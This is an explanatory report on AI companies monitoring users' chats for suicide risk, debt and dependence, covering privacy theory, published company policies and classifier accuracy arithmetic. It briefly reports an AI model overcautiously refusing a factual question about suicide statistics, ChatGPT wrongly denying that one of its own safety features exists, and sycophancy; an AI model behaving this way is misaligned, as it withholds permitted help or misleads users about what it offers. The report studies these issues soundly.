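# The privacy cost of AI systems that monitor users for their own protection

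## What is protective monitoring, and what does it see?

Protective monitoring means collecting or analysing a person's data to detect and reduce harm to that person. Banks and gambling firms monitor transactions this way, schools monitor pupils' accounts, and companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini monitor conversations. People use these assistants for work and also tell them their worries about money, health and family, so the companies hold a lot of material that could show when someone is in trouble. Supporters think monitoring could reach people whom nobody else would notice, while critics object to a private company going through confidences and drawing its own conclusions.

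Dana, an invented user, is 34 and started using an assistant in March to tidy up spreadsheets for work. By June she was asking it how to move balances between four credit cards. Now, in September, she opens it most nights between two and four in the morning, mentions that she hasn't slept properly in weeks, and tells it things she has stopped telling her sister. One night, halfway through a question about a payday loan, she types "I can't keep doing this." She may mean the loans, or she may be thinking about suicide. The company that runs the assistant has all of these messages and the time she sent each one. What should it notice, and what, if anything, should it do?

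The assistant will answer Dana's sentence whether or not the company monitors anyone. A good answer might ask what she means or point her to a crisis line. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) similarly proposes a gentle warning with a link to confidential support when a user's language indicates serious distress, and longer-term storage of chats only for those who opt in. Such a reply leaves no record beyond the conversation itself. Monitoring begins when a system produces a separate result about Dana, which the company can store, count or pass on. Replying and monitoring can be hard to separate because the same words can trigger both.

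Companies also look for threats to other people. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "proactive referral". It distinguishes such reports from alerts to a guardian, a contact the user has named or a crisis service, because an alert mostly leads to care, while a report to the police can turn a conversation into evidence. The same software can search for threats to others and for signs that a user is at risk. But the argument for reporting a threat is that it protects someone else, and in Dana's chats only Dana is at risk.

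Advertisers would also like to know that Dana is awake and in debt. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) traces how scripts from outside tracking companies on chat sites send conversation titles, and on some platforms the prompts themselves, to the trackers' servers. An advertiser could draw the same inference as a protective system. Only the intended beneficiary differs, and that is easy to change once the inference exists.

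### Five steps

Protective monitoring runs through five steps: collect, infer, flag, review and act. Each one leaves information in the world that wasn't there before.

Collecting adds the least, because the company already needs Dana's text in order to answer it. The main change is that the company keeps the text. After six months, it has a log of when she is awake, which she never meant to provide.

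Then a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) scores the record as showing likely money trouble, poor sleep and rising reliance. Dana didn't write any of these judgments. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, calls such products higher-order data. Her best-known example is the American retailer Target, which worked out from purchase records which of its customers were pregnant. Shoppers may accept that a shop knows what they bought and still be appalled that it knows they are pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that the rules covering raw data don't also cover whatever can be derived from it, though companies tend to assume they do. If an insurer infers heart disease from a fitness tracker's step counts and weights, it now holds information for which people expect medical confidentiality. By the same reasoning, Dana's agreement to let a company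 store her budget questions doesn't settle whether it may hold an estimate of her state of mind.

A flag turns the estimate into a decision. Someone at the company has chosen a threshold, Dana's score crosses it, and her account now carries a dated mark that can outlast the mood behind it. (How often such marks are right is a hard question of its own.)

In human review, a member of staff or a contractor opens the conversation. This is the first stage of monitoring at which a person sees what the user wrote. To work out what "I can't keep doing this" meant, the reviewer has to read the surrounding messages, including those about the credit cards and the sister, so a more careful review is also more intrusive. Some systems skip human review and go straight from flag to action.

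The action may range from showing a helpline number to sending a police officer to Dana's door. If the company alerts someone outside, that person learns that Dana is thought to be at risk, and Dana will probably learn about the monitoring.

Cheon and colleagues divide the process slightly differently, into conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. They compare every stage with the original conversation instead of with the stage just before it. This is a sensible precaution because each step may change only a little, and a company that justifies each step by the previous one can end up far from what the user originally discussed. The final stage matters because whoever receives a report may use it for something else.

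### How much, and for whom

Two systems can both go through all five steps and intrude to very different degrees, depending partly on whether the company analyses a message, a conversation, or months of account history. Dana's sentence is nearly impossible to interpret on its own. Her conversation that night makes it more likely that she meant the loans. Six months of history makes the worse reading harder to dismiss, but to use it the company has to combine things she said on separate occasions for separate reasons. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), on assistants that remember earlier sessions, attributes part of the privacy harm to combining information this way. Transferring information between conversations can be wrong even if the company had legitimate access to each one.

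The other scale is who receives the result: the model alone, company staff, a contact the user has chosen, or the state. The two scales are independent. A company could send one alarming message to the police, or it could analyse a year of chats and use the result only to suggest that the user take a break.

The ranking of recipients is rough, since some people would much rather have a stranger in an office know about their debts than their own sister. There is also some evidence that users care about the terms of sharing at least as much as who receives the data. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a survey in which 300 ChatGPT users judged invented cases of data sharing, and safeguards such as anonymisation mattered more to them than the recipient's trustworthiness. Anonymisation wouldn't work in Dana's case, because phoning her sister requires knowing who Dana is. The paper's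 own participants had detailed views about what the assistant should know and much sparser ones about the company behind it. If that holds more widely, many users haven't formed an opinion about most of this scale, because they picture only its first point.

### Crisis, debt and dependence

The harms that protective monitoring targets leave different evidence, and this decides how far along the first scale a company has to go.

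A suicidal crisis is acute, and people often put it into words. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million ChatGPT users each week have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. When the indicator is explicit, monitoring may be able to detect the crisis from one conversation, and sometimes from one message.

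Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give an idea of what a single conversation can reveal. They started with 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a larger model graded the rest for several conditions, on a scale from none to severe. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, a grade meant for people in acute crisis or whose safety is in immediate doubt. The category covers isolation and major upheavals in life as well as suicide. *Who's in Charge?* estimates that a service with 100 million conversations a day would see about 300,000 of these daily. No plausible team of reviewers could read that many, so the threshold for flagging a conversation would largely determine how it is handled.

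Financial harm is well suited to monitoring because it shows up in numbers, such as deposits, balances and missed payments, and a rule can set an exact threshold for them. But a loss that ruins one customer may be trivial to another, so the firm also needs to know what each customer can afford, which requires more data, usually from a third party. The company behind an AI assistant doesn't ordinarily see a user's bank account, only what the user types about it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support, and found that they shared diagnoses, accounts of trauma and details of their finances, often while using the assistant for something unrelated. The company therefore gets patchy, self-reported financial data, mixed in with everything else users tell the assistant.

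Emotional dependence means a reliance on the assistant that harms the user or displaces other relationships. It has no agreed clinical definition, and no single message proves it. Sharma and colleagues tried to grade reliance, but privacy restrictions limited them to one transcript at a time, and their example of severe reliance is a user who says she can't get through the day without the assistant. Many dependent users will never say so, and some won't know they are dependent. "I actually don't remember how I got started," one of Vecchione's participants said of her shift from practical questions to personal ones. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, likewise describes dependence as a growing habit of turning to the companion for reassurance. A company can detect that growth only by comparing a user's current behavior with an earlier period.

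*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, provides the most direct evidence on which patterns of use matter. The 74 who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. The dependent group typically said their use had "increased a lot", and the others said theirs had "increased a little". Session length did not distinguish the groups, so a timer that tells a user she has been chatting for three hours, the least intrusive sort of check, may be a poor way to detect dependence.

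The survey is limited because the dependence is self-declared and much of it concerns schoolwork and decisions. The typical member of the dependent group strongly disagreed that they were *emotionally* dependent on chatbots. Members of this group also tended to disagree with the items on existing dependence scales, so either the scales miss something or the young adults meant something else by "dependence". Frequency and change over time are plausible signals of emotional dependence, but they are not established.

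Even a clear pattern of use can have more than one explanation. Several of Vecchione's participants had lost access to therapy or used the assistant at hours when no therapist was available, and Vecchione and coauthors warn that apparent overreliance may reflect the failure of other support. From the outside, such use looks the same as Dana's at three in the morning. Dependence is the least clearly defined of the three harms, yet detecting it requires the longest record.

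### Judging the flow

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can help explain what, if anything, is wrong with this monitoring. Under the theory, information carries the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, and a flow of information respects privacy when it follows those norms. *6.6.3 Privacy*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives an example. Many people wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would be unhappy if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. The records are equally sensitive in both cases, but the recipient and the terms differ.

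A full description of a flow includes the person the information concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the condition under which it moves, such as confidence, consent or payment. Cheon and colleagues treat a change in any of these as a new flow that needs its own justification. Suppose Dana sends a question about credit cards to get an answer. The condition changes when a classifier processes her question to check on her, the type of information changes when the classifier produces an estimate of her mental state, and the recipient changes when a reviewer opens her question.

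The theory can allow new flows of information. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of settled norms, then compares the old and new flows by how they affect the interests of those involved, wider values such as autonomy, and, most distinctively, the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which undermines their care. The purposes of medicine can also favour disclosure, as when doctors report contagious diseases to public health officials.

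Applying this to assistants is harder than applying it to doctors, because there are few settled norms to presume in favour of. Cheon and colleagues start from the baseline that companies use conversations only to produce replies and must justify any other use, which they acknowledge is a value judgement rather than a norm they observed among users. Someone who thinks people confide despair in the hope of getting help could pick a different baseline. Users' expectations may not settle the question either. Many believe that American health privacy law protects their chats, according to *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, but on most platforms it doesn't.

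So contextual integrity is good at showing that something has changed, and less good at showing whether a particular benefit is worth the change. For that, lawyers have the proportionality test. Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, a lecture by the President of the UK Supreme Court, traces its British form to a 2013 judgment of his own, which borrowed from Canadian law. It asks:

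1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have served without compromising the aim unacceptably?
4. Does the benefit outweigh the severity of the effects on the people concerned?

British courts apply the test to public authorities, so it applies to an AI company only by analogy, but it is still useful, mostly because of the question about balance. Reed explains that the other questions all depend on the purpose of the measure, and a purpose like preventing suicide can justify nearly anything. The balance question also covers what the measure does to people, and it counts the aim only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". In Dana's case, that means weighing the reading, the label and the possible phone call against this particular monitoring's contribution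 to preventing suicide, which may count for much less than the whole aim.

Judges can apply the same test and reach different conclusions. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Shvidler v Secretary of State* (2025) describes a case about freezing a British citizen's assets to put pressure on Russia. The majority required only that the freeze plausibly contribute to that aim, and found that it did. Lord Leggatt dissented, finding no rational connection between the freeze and the aim and calling the freeze oppressive. People who disagree about protective monitoring often also disagree about how much proof of benefit to require before the intrusion starts.

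Reed also makes the point, which helps the companies, that a general rule can be proportionate even though it produces hard cases. A threshold that applies to every user will sometimes catch a woman who only meant the loans. That doesn't make the threshold disproportionate, but it does make it important to know how many such women there are and what happens to them next.

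## What do AI companies watch for, and whom do they tell?

If Dana uses ChatGPT, her sister might get a text message about that sentence, but only if Dana had already chosen her in the settings. If Dana uses Claude, the last step in the published procedure is to show her a banner with a helpline. Policies differ between companies and change every few months, so the date of each policy matters.

Most of the public information comes from the companies themselves, which describe their safeguards at length but say little about how often their flags are wrong. The widest comparison is *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote it for a workshop that OpenAI hosted, though they also criticize ChatGPT. They found that, as of February 2026, every major company except China's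 DeepSeek had some public policy on self-harm, and most pointed users to crisis services. Far fewer documented how they detect risk or judge whether their response works.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI published three estimates for ChatGPT users active in a given week, including the one for suicidal planning. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the shares of users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplies those shares by more than 800 million weekly users to get the rough head counts in the last column.

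| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit hints and suicidal thoughts.

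To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation and had outside clinicians check the definitions. An automated system then searched real conversations for matches. Matches are so rare that a small change in method can change the result substantially. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a system tuned to find a useful share of the real cases will also pick up false positives, much as an accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It doesn't publish how many false positives its system produces, or say whether the system covered every conversation or a sample, so the 1.2 million could be much too high or much too low.

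OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially and that later estimates might not be comparable, but none seem to have appeared since. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the October 2025 data in September 2026.

Estimating what share of messages hint at suicide requires running messages through some kind of classifier, and estimating the share of users requires grouping the results by account. OpenAI could have done this on a sample, and methods exist for producing such totals without exposing individual chats. But the people it counted were ordinary users who hadn't asked anyone to check on them. OpenAI had already collected their messages and inferred something about their state of mind, covering both suicide and attachment, and it held those inferences at least long enough to count them.

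### Replies and notes

OpenAI's mildest action is to switch the user to a different model. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it says apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI doesn't notify anyone else as part of the switch itself.

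However, one chat may not contain enough information to assess a user's risk. Clinicians treat past self-harm and suicide attempts as the strongest predictors of suicide, as Saltz and Leibowicz explain, and most assistants have no record of either. In November 2025 the child safety group Common Sense Media, working with Stanford psychiatrists, tested chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and found that they had improved at handling explicit statements but often missed warning signs that built up gradually within a conversation.

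OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a partial remedy called a safety summary. A specially trained model writes a short factual note about something worrying in one conversation, and ChatGPT can use the note in a later one. If Dana had talked about suicide in August, the note could change how ChatGPT interprets "I can't keep doing this" in September. OpenAI tested the update on deliberately difficult cases spread across several conversations, and safe responses in cases involving suicide and self-harm improved by 39%.

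The improvement depends on the kind of transfer between conversations that *Beyond Disclosure* warns about. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. It doesn't say how long that is, or whether a user can read or correct her own note. Correction would matter because at least some of the notes got something wrong. In OpenAI's evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy.

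### Trusted Contact

At the start of 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support, although some sent cases of imminent danger to internal reviewers. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, given "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". It might, however, report threats to other people.

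On 7 May 2026, OpenAI gave adults a way to have someone outside the company notified, which it announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user named Dana, for example, could pick her sister. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, gives the details as of August.

1. Dana opens her settings and enters her sister's email address and, if she likes, a phone number. She can name only one person.
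2. Her sister receives an invitation that explains the role and includes Dana's name and email address. She has a week to accept, after which the invitation expires and Dana can choose someone else.
3. Automated systems look for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. If they find it, ChatGPT tells Dana that it may notify her sister, and suggests ways for Dana to start the conversation herself.
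4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI notifies her sister by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

The notification names Dana, says she discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and encourages her sister to reach out. It links to advice on how to have that conversation and warns that the system may have misread what Dana said. It contains no quotations or transcript.

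Because the alert leaves out the chat, Dana's sister won't learn details such as the payday loan. But she is told that Dana may be suicidal, which is probably the most sensitive thing in the record, and she can't see the messages that would help her judge whether it's true. A fuller alert would be easier to check but would reveal more. OpenAI's choice is probably the better one, since her sister can ask Dana.

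Dana also gets her warning before any reviewer opens the chat. According to the help page, if she doesn't receive the warning, OpenAI won't send the conversation for human review or notify her contact. So she knows a stranger may be about to read what she wrote, but OpenAI describes no way to stop the review at that point. She can remove her contact at any time, but it's unclear whether that would stop an alert already under way.

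The May announcement refers to self-harm, while the help page refers to suicide, which is narrower. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't publish the threshold for a flag, the number of reviewers, how much of a chat they read or how many alerts they have sent. There may be too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it has to review. One worker, Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. If the group is still that small, reviewing every alert within an hour will be difficult.

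The contact gives up some privacy too. OpenAI receives the sister's details from Dana before the sister has agreed, and it may share information about the arrangement with authorities when legally required or necessary for safety. If she later asks OpenAI's support staff to remove her, it can take up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

Trusted Contact depends on people knowing it exists, and NPR had trouble finding it. Its reporter Rhitu Chatterjee, her editor and several other ChatGPT users she checked with had never seen a notice about it. Her colleague Megan Lim created a new account and saw no mention of it while signing up. When Lim asked about it, ChatGPT replied that it saw no such feature and that she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself after Chatterjee insisted. Lim had just picked a voice and seems to have been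 speaking rather than typing, and OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't work in voice mode yet. That could explain the wrong answer, but someone in trouble who asked the same question could get it too.

OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been "good" but gave no numbers. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature when it detects suicidal thoughts in a typed chat. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would rather OpenAI offered it to everyone before an emergency. People who had experienced suicidal thoughts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside in focus groups that they, too, wanted to set up a contact in advance, while thinking clearly.

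Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people who have never confided in anyone may be more reluctant to act on a chatbot's suggestion, because seriously suicidal people tend to believe they are a burden. If she is right, the feature will mostly reach people who already have someone they talk to, and may not reach Dana, who has stopped telling her sister things.

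### Teenagers, and adults who look like teenagers

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025, before it had anything similar for adults. As OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* described them in August 2026, they work much like Trusted Contact. Automated systems detect a serious self-harm concern, trained reviewers assess it, and the parent receives a short notification but no access to the chats.

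The teenager's consent is weaker. A teenager has to agree to link accounts, but the link also lets the parent control other settings, such as the hours when ChatGPT is available, and the alerts are on by default. CTV News' *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teen safety* reports that parents can opt out of the alerts. A teenager can stop them by unlinking the accounts, but the parent is then notified. Parents also get an alert if OpenAI bans the account over conversations about violence, so the alerts cover discipline as well as concern for the child.

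The alerts don't always reach parents. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of this failure. The same week, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the version of ChatGPT for under-18s had failed Common Sense Media's tests in five areas.

Age prediction needs no enrolment. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that a model would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, current in November 2026, also lists the general topics a user talks about. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the teenage version, which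 restricts some content and features.

An adult whom the model mistakes for a teenager can keep using that version or prove her age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops analysing her habits to predict her age. But to end the analysis this way, she has to give another company a picture of her face, and it isn't clear that this is better for her privacy. She can also object by email. Neither page gives an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many adults face this choice.

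### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI

The other companies have published less. Anthropic set out its approach in December 2025, and Saltz and Leibowicz summarise Google's and Meta's as of February 2026. For an adult who writes about suicide, the procedures compare like this:

| Company | What it checks | What a flag leads to | Human review | Alert to someone outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
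| OpenAI | Messages, conversations and notes from earlier ones | Safer replies, helplines, possible review | Before any alert | The user's chosen contact |
| Anthropic | The active conversation | A helpline banner | None described | None described |
| Google | The prompt | Crisis resources in place of an answer | None described | None described |
| Meta | Text in products whose developers use its classifier | Blocking or a banner, if the developer chooses | None described | None described |

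Anthropic's classifier flags fiction about suicide as well as users who may be suicidal, and an undated protocol from Anthropic adds people who ask how to help somebody else. A flag is therefore hardly a judgement about the user. Flagging this broadly is sensible when the result is a banner, which a novelist can ignore, but it would be reckless if the result were a message to the novelist's family.

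The protocol also mentions internal procedures for concerns that reach Anthropic in other ways, such as through a report from another person. Staff then assess how specific and imminent the risk is. The protocol doesn't specify whom staff may contact or how long Anthropic keeps a record of a flag. The Florida arrest showed that the company does contact the authorities about some threats to others.

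Anthropic does describe review in one case, when a user mentions being under 18. Claude is for adults only, so a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. In December 2025 it was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is underage. A 16-year-old who confides in Claude may therefore lose access to it, while ChatGPT may move the same teenager to a restricted version and alert a parent if their accounts are linked.

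Google's approach requires the least knowledge of the user and little analysis of their history. When Gemini classifies a prompt as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, it shows crisis resources and doesn't continue the conversation. But Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off in a crisis may be harmful. They also cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which Gemini didn't directly answer even a factual question about how many Americans die by suicide each year. A system that uses little context may have to respond to a student and a person in crisis in the same way.

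Meta's main entry in the comparison is Llama Guard, a classifier for developers who build products on Meta's Llama models. Its categories include suicide and self-harm, but each developer decides whether to use it and what to do with the results. Users may therefore not know whether a product is checking their conversations. Meta already had parental controls for teen accounts on its own services by September 2025, according to DRG News (2025).

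Saltz and Leibowicz mention Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, but leave companion apps like it out of their comparison. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in 2025 into how Character.AI, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and others protect children and teenagers.

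In June 2026, the Partnership on AI followed the primer with *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, a review that sorts the companies' responses into six types. The companies agree on referring users to a hotline but disagree about what else an assistant should do. Their approaches range from refusing to continue to offering techniques borrowed from therapy, such as ChatGPT's "grounding" exercises, which direct a distressed person's attention to what she can see and hear.

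AI companies share several unsolved problems, including how to recognise suicidal language across cultures, how to comply with laws that may contradict each other, and how to hand over a user who would rather keep talking to the AI. Clinicians use the term "warm handoff" for personally connecting a patient with the next source of help, and participants at the March workshop thought that AI companies had largely failed to work out an equivalent. Texting Dana's sister comes closer than giving Dana a phone number, but the two of them still have to get in touch on their own.

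### Dependence and debt

OpenAI has made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests, but its main response is to change how the model talks. For example, it trains ChatGPT to welcome conversation with a user who says she prefers talking to AI over real people, while encouraging her to connect with others. OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update led to about 80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance. This approach helps protect privacy because the model can answer everyone this way without the company labelling anyone as dependent.

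ChatGPT may also suggest a break after extended use, a feature OpenAI described in 2025 as reminders during long sessions. But in the survey by Milton and colleagues, session length didn't indicate dependence. Frequency of use and growth in use over time are more promising signals, but OpenAI doesn't describe using them to detect dependence. Its safety summaries carry information from one conversation to another, but they cover only self-harm and harm to others.

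OpenAI's age prediction already uses the hours when someone is active and her patterns of use over time, which is close to the data needed to detect dependence. The company could use the same data to look for dependence in Dana without collecting anything new from her, and she might not notice.

Anthropic's December 2025 post discusses a related problem, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic trains and tests Claude to do this less, but the post doesn't mention tracking an individual's reliance across sessions. Saltz and Leibowicz's comparison covers only suicide and self-harm, so it doesn't show what Google and Meta do about dependence.

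None of these policies lists financial harm as something to watch for. They mostly cover mental health and the protection of teenagers, so the companies could still check for money trouble elsewhere. Under the published procedures, Dana's months of questions about credit cards would lead to an alert only if something she typed suggested a risk of suicide.

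## How often are the alerts right, and does acting on them help?

Suppose a classifier flags Dana after she types "I can't keep doing this." The chance that she is suicidal depends on how accurate the classifier is and what share of users are suicidal. People who forget that share will think a flag is far more reliable than it is.

Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom a system flags, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it doesn't flag. Dana's sister would want a third measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who really are at risk.

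### The arithmetic of rare cases

If 0.15% of a million weekly users are at risk, that is 1,500 people. (The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.) A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,350 of those 1,500 people and miss 150. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its flags would be right.

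Perfect sensitivity would barely help, raising the figure to 13%. Better specificity helps a lot:

| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags per million users | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Wrong flags per million users | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% |
| All flags per week, 800 million users | 9.1 million | 1.9 million |
| Wrong flags per week, 800 million users | 8 million | 0.8 million |

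These error rates are invented, but they show why human review is hard at ChatGPT's scale. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and works 40 hours a week, OpenAI would need nearly 19,000 reviewers at 99% specificity and about 3,900 at 99.9%. It can manage with fewer because it reviews chats for Trusted Contact only when the user has enrolled, but it would need more if more users enrolled.

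Review does remove mistakes. In the earlier example of a million users and a 99% classifier, if reviewers confirm 90% of the right flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the others, they send alerts for 1,215 people at risk and about 500 who aren't, so 71% of the alerts are right. To reach that accuracy, though, they have to open the private conversations of almost 10,000 people who aren't at risk.

The example also understates false positives because it counts each user only once. A classifier that checks every conversation can make a mistake in each one. With 99.9% specificity per conversation, someone who has 20 conversations a week has about a 2% chance of at least one false flag in a given week, if the mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, since a crime novelist will set off the same classifier repeatedly. Either way, the false positives fall mostly on heavy users and on people who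 write about dark subjects.

### Recognising what people write

Some real systems do about as well as the invented one. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations from late 2025 with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they had a stake in the result, but part of their check was demanding. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model judge had flagged all six, plus five of the other 594, giving a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%.

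With only six cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The share of flags that were right, 55%, also depends heavily on the setting, because people go to Ash to talk about their mental health and about 1% of the sampled conversations involved suicide or self-harm. At the worked example's rate of 0.15%, the same error rates would mean that only about 15% of flags were right.

The judge was an auditing tool. In live conversations, Ash relies on a separate classifier, which missed at least 80 of the 20,000 conversations in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In 77 of those 80, Ash still gave the user crisis resources in its reply. This is encouraging for people worried about monitoring, because a model that responds well by itself can help users the classifier misses.

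Good models now rarely mishandle plainly unsafe prompts. Stamatis and colleagues also tested Ash and six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on a benchmark of such prompts, and all of them responded appropriately almost every time.

Hints of suicidal thoughts are harder to detect than direct statements. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) gave three small open-source mental health chatbots 50 direct crisis prompts, and the chatbots offered crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. The researchers then had another model play patients who revealed suicidal thoughts gradually, for example by wondering whether anyone would notice if they were gone. All three chatbots missed the danger in some of these conversations. The test was designed to find failures, so it doesn't show how common they are, and the chatbots are much weaker than the assistants most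 people use. But Common Sense Media's tests found a similar weakness in the leading assistants.

In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson describes a chatbot that treated a message about wondering about death lately as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Private language is even harder to interpret. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk, and the classifier didn't trigger when the user later wrote only in that code.

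An obvious remedy is to look at more of what people write. Chandra and colleagues recommend adding up signals across messages and sessions, lowering the alert threshold for users whose history suggests risk, and sending patterns of sustained distress to human reviewers. These changes would probably catch more people who, like Dana, never say anything explicit, but they also require keeping a longer record of what users write and having more people read it.

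A company can't assume that better detection will improve its chatbot's replies. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on messages that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in some runs they told the model that the message expressed suicidal ideation. The models engaged more in those runs, but their replies didn't become reliably safer and may have become riskier.

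### Predicting what people do

A clinician can usually judge whether Dana has expressed suicidal thoughts by reading what she wrote. Predicting whether she will act on them is much harder. Most people who think about suicide don't die by it, so a flag can be right about what Dana said and still be a poor predictor of what she will do.

Psychiatrists have tried for decades to predict suicide, mostly from health records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of 0.80 or better, but for most, no more than 1% of the people classed as high-risk went on to die by suicide. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a model can be right about nearly everyone by predicting that nearly everyone will live.

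Machine learning is no better than the old paper questionnaires at predicting suicide and self-harm. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and found that sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. Some studies had reported much higher positive predictive values, but often because the researchers had assembled a sample in which half the people had harmed themselves.

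Spittal and colleagues then calculated how often the same model's flags would be right in different populations, assuming that a flagged person's odds of the outcome are ten times those of the population as a whole. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, 0.1% of flags would be right. Among people who have just left hospital after self-harm, 16% of whom return for self-harm within a year, 66% of flags would be right. An AI company's users are much closer to the general population than to the hospital patients.

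The review concludes that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. It recommends that hospitals offer every self-harm patient an assessment of their needs and effective aftercare. A roughly similar approach for AI would be to train an assistant to respond kindly to everyone who sounds desperate, without first trying to predict which of them will die.

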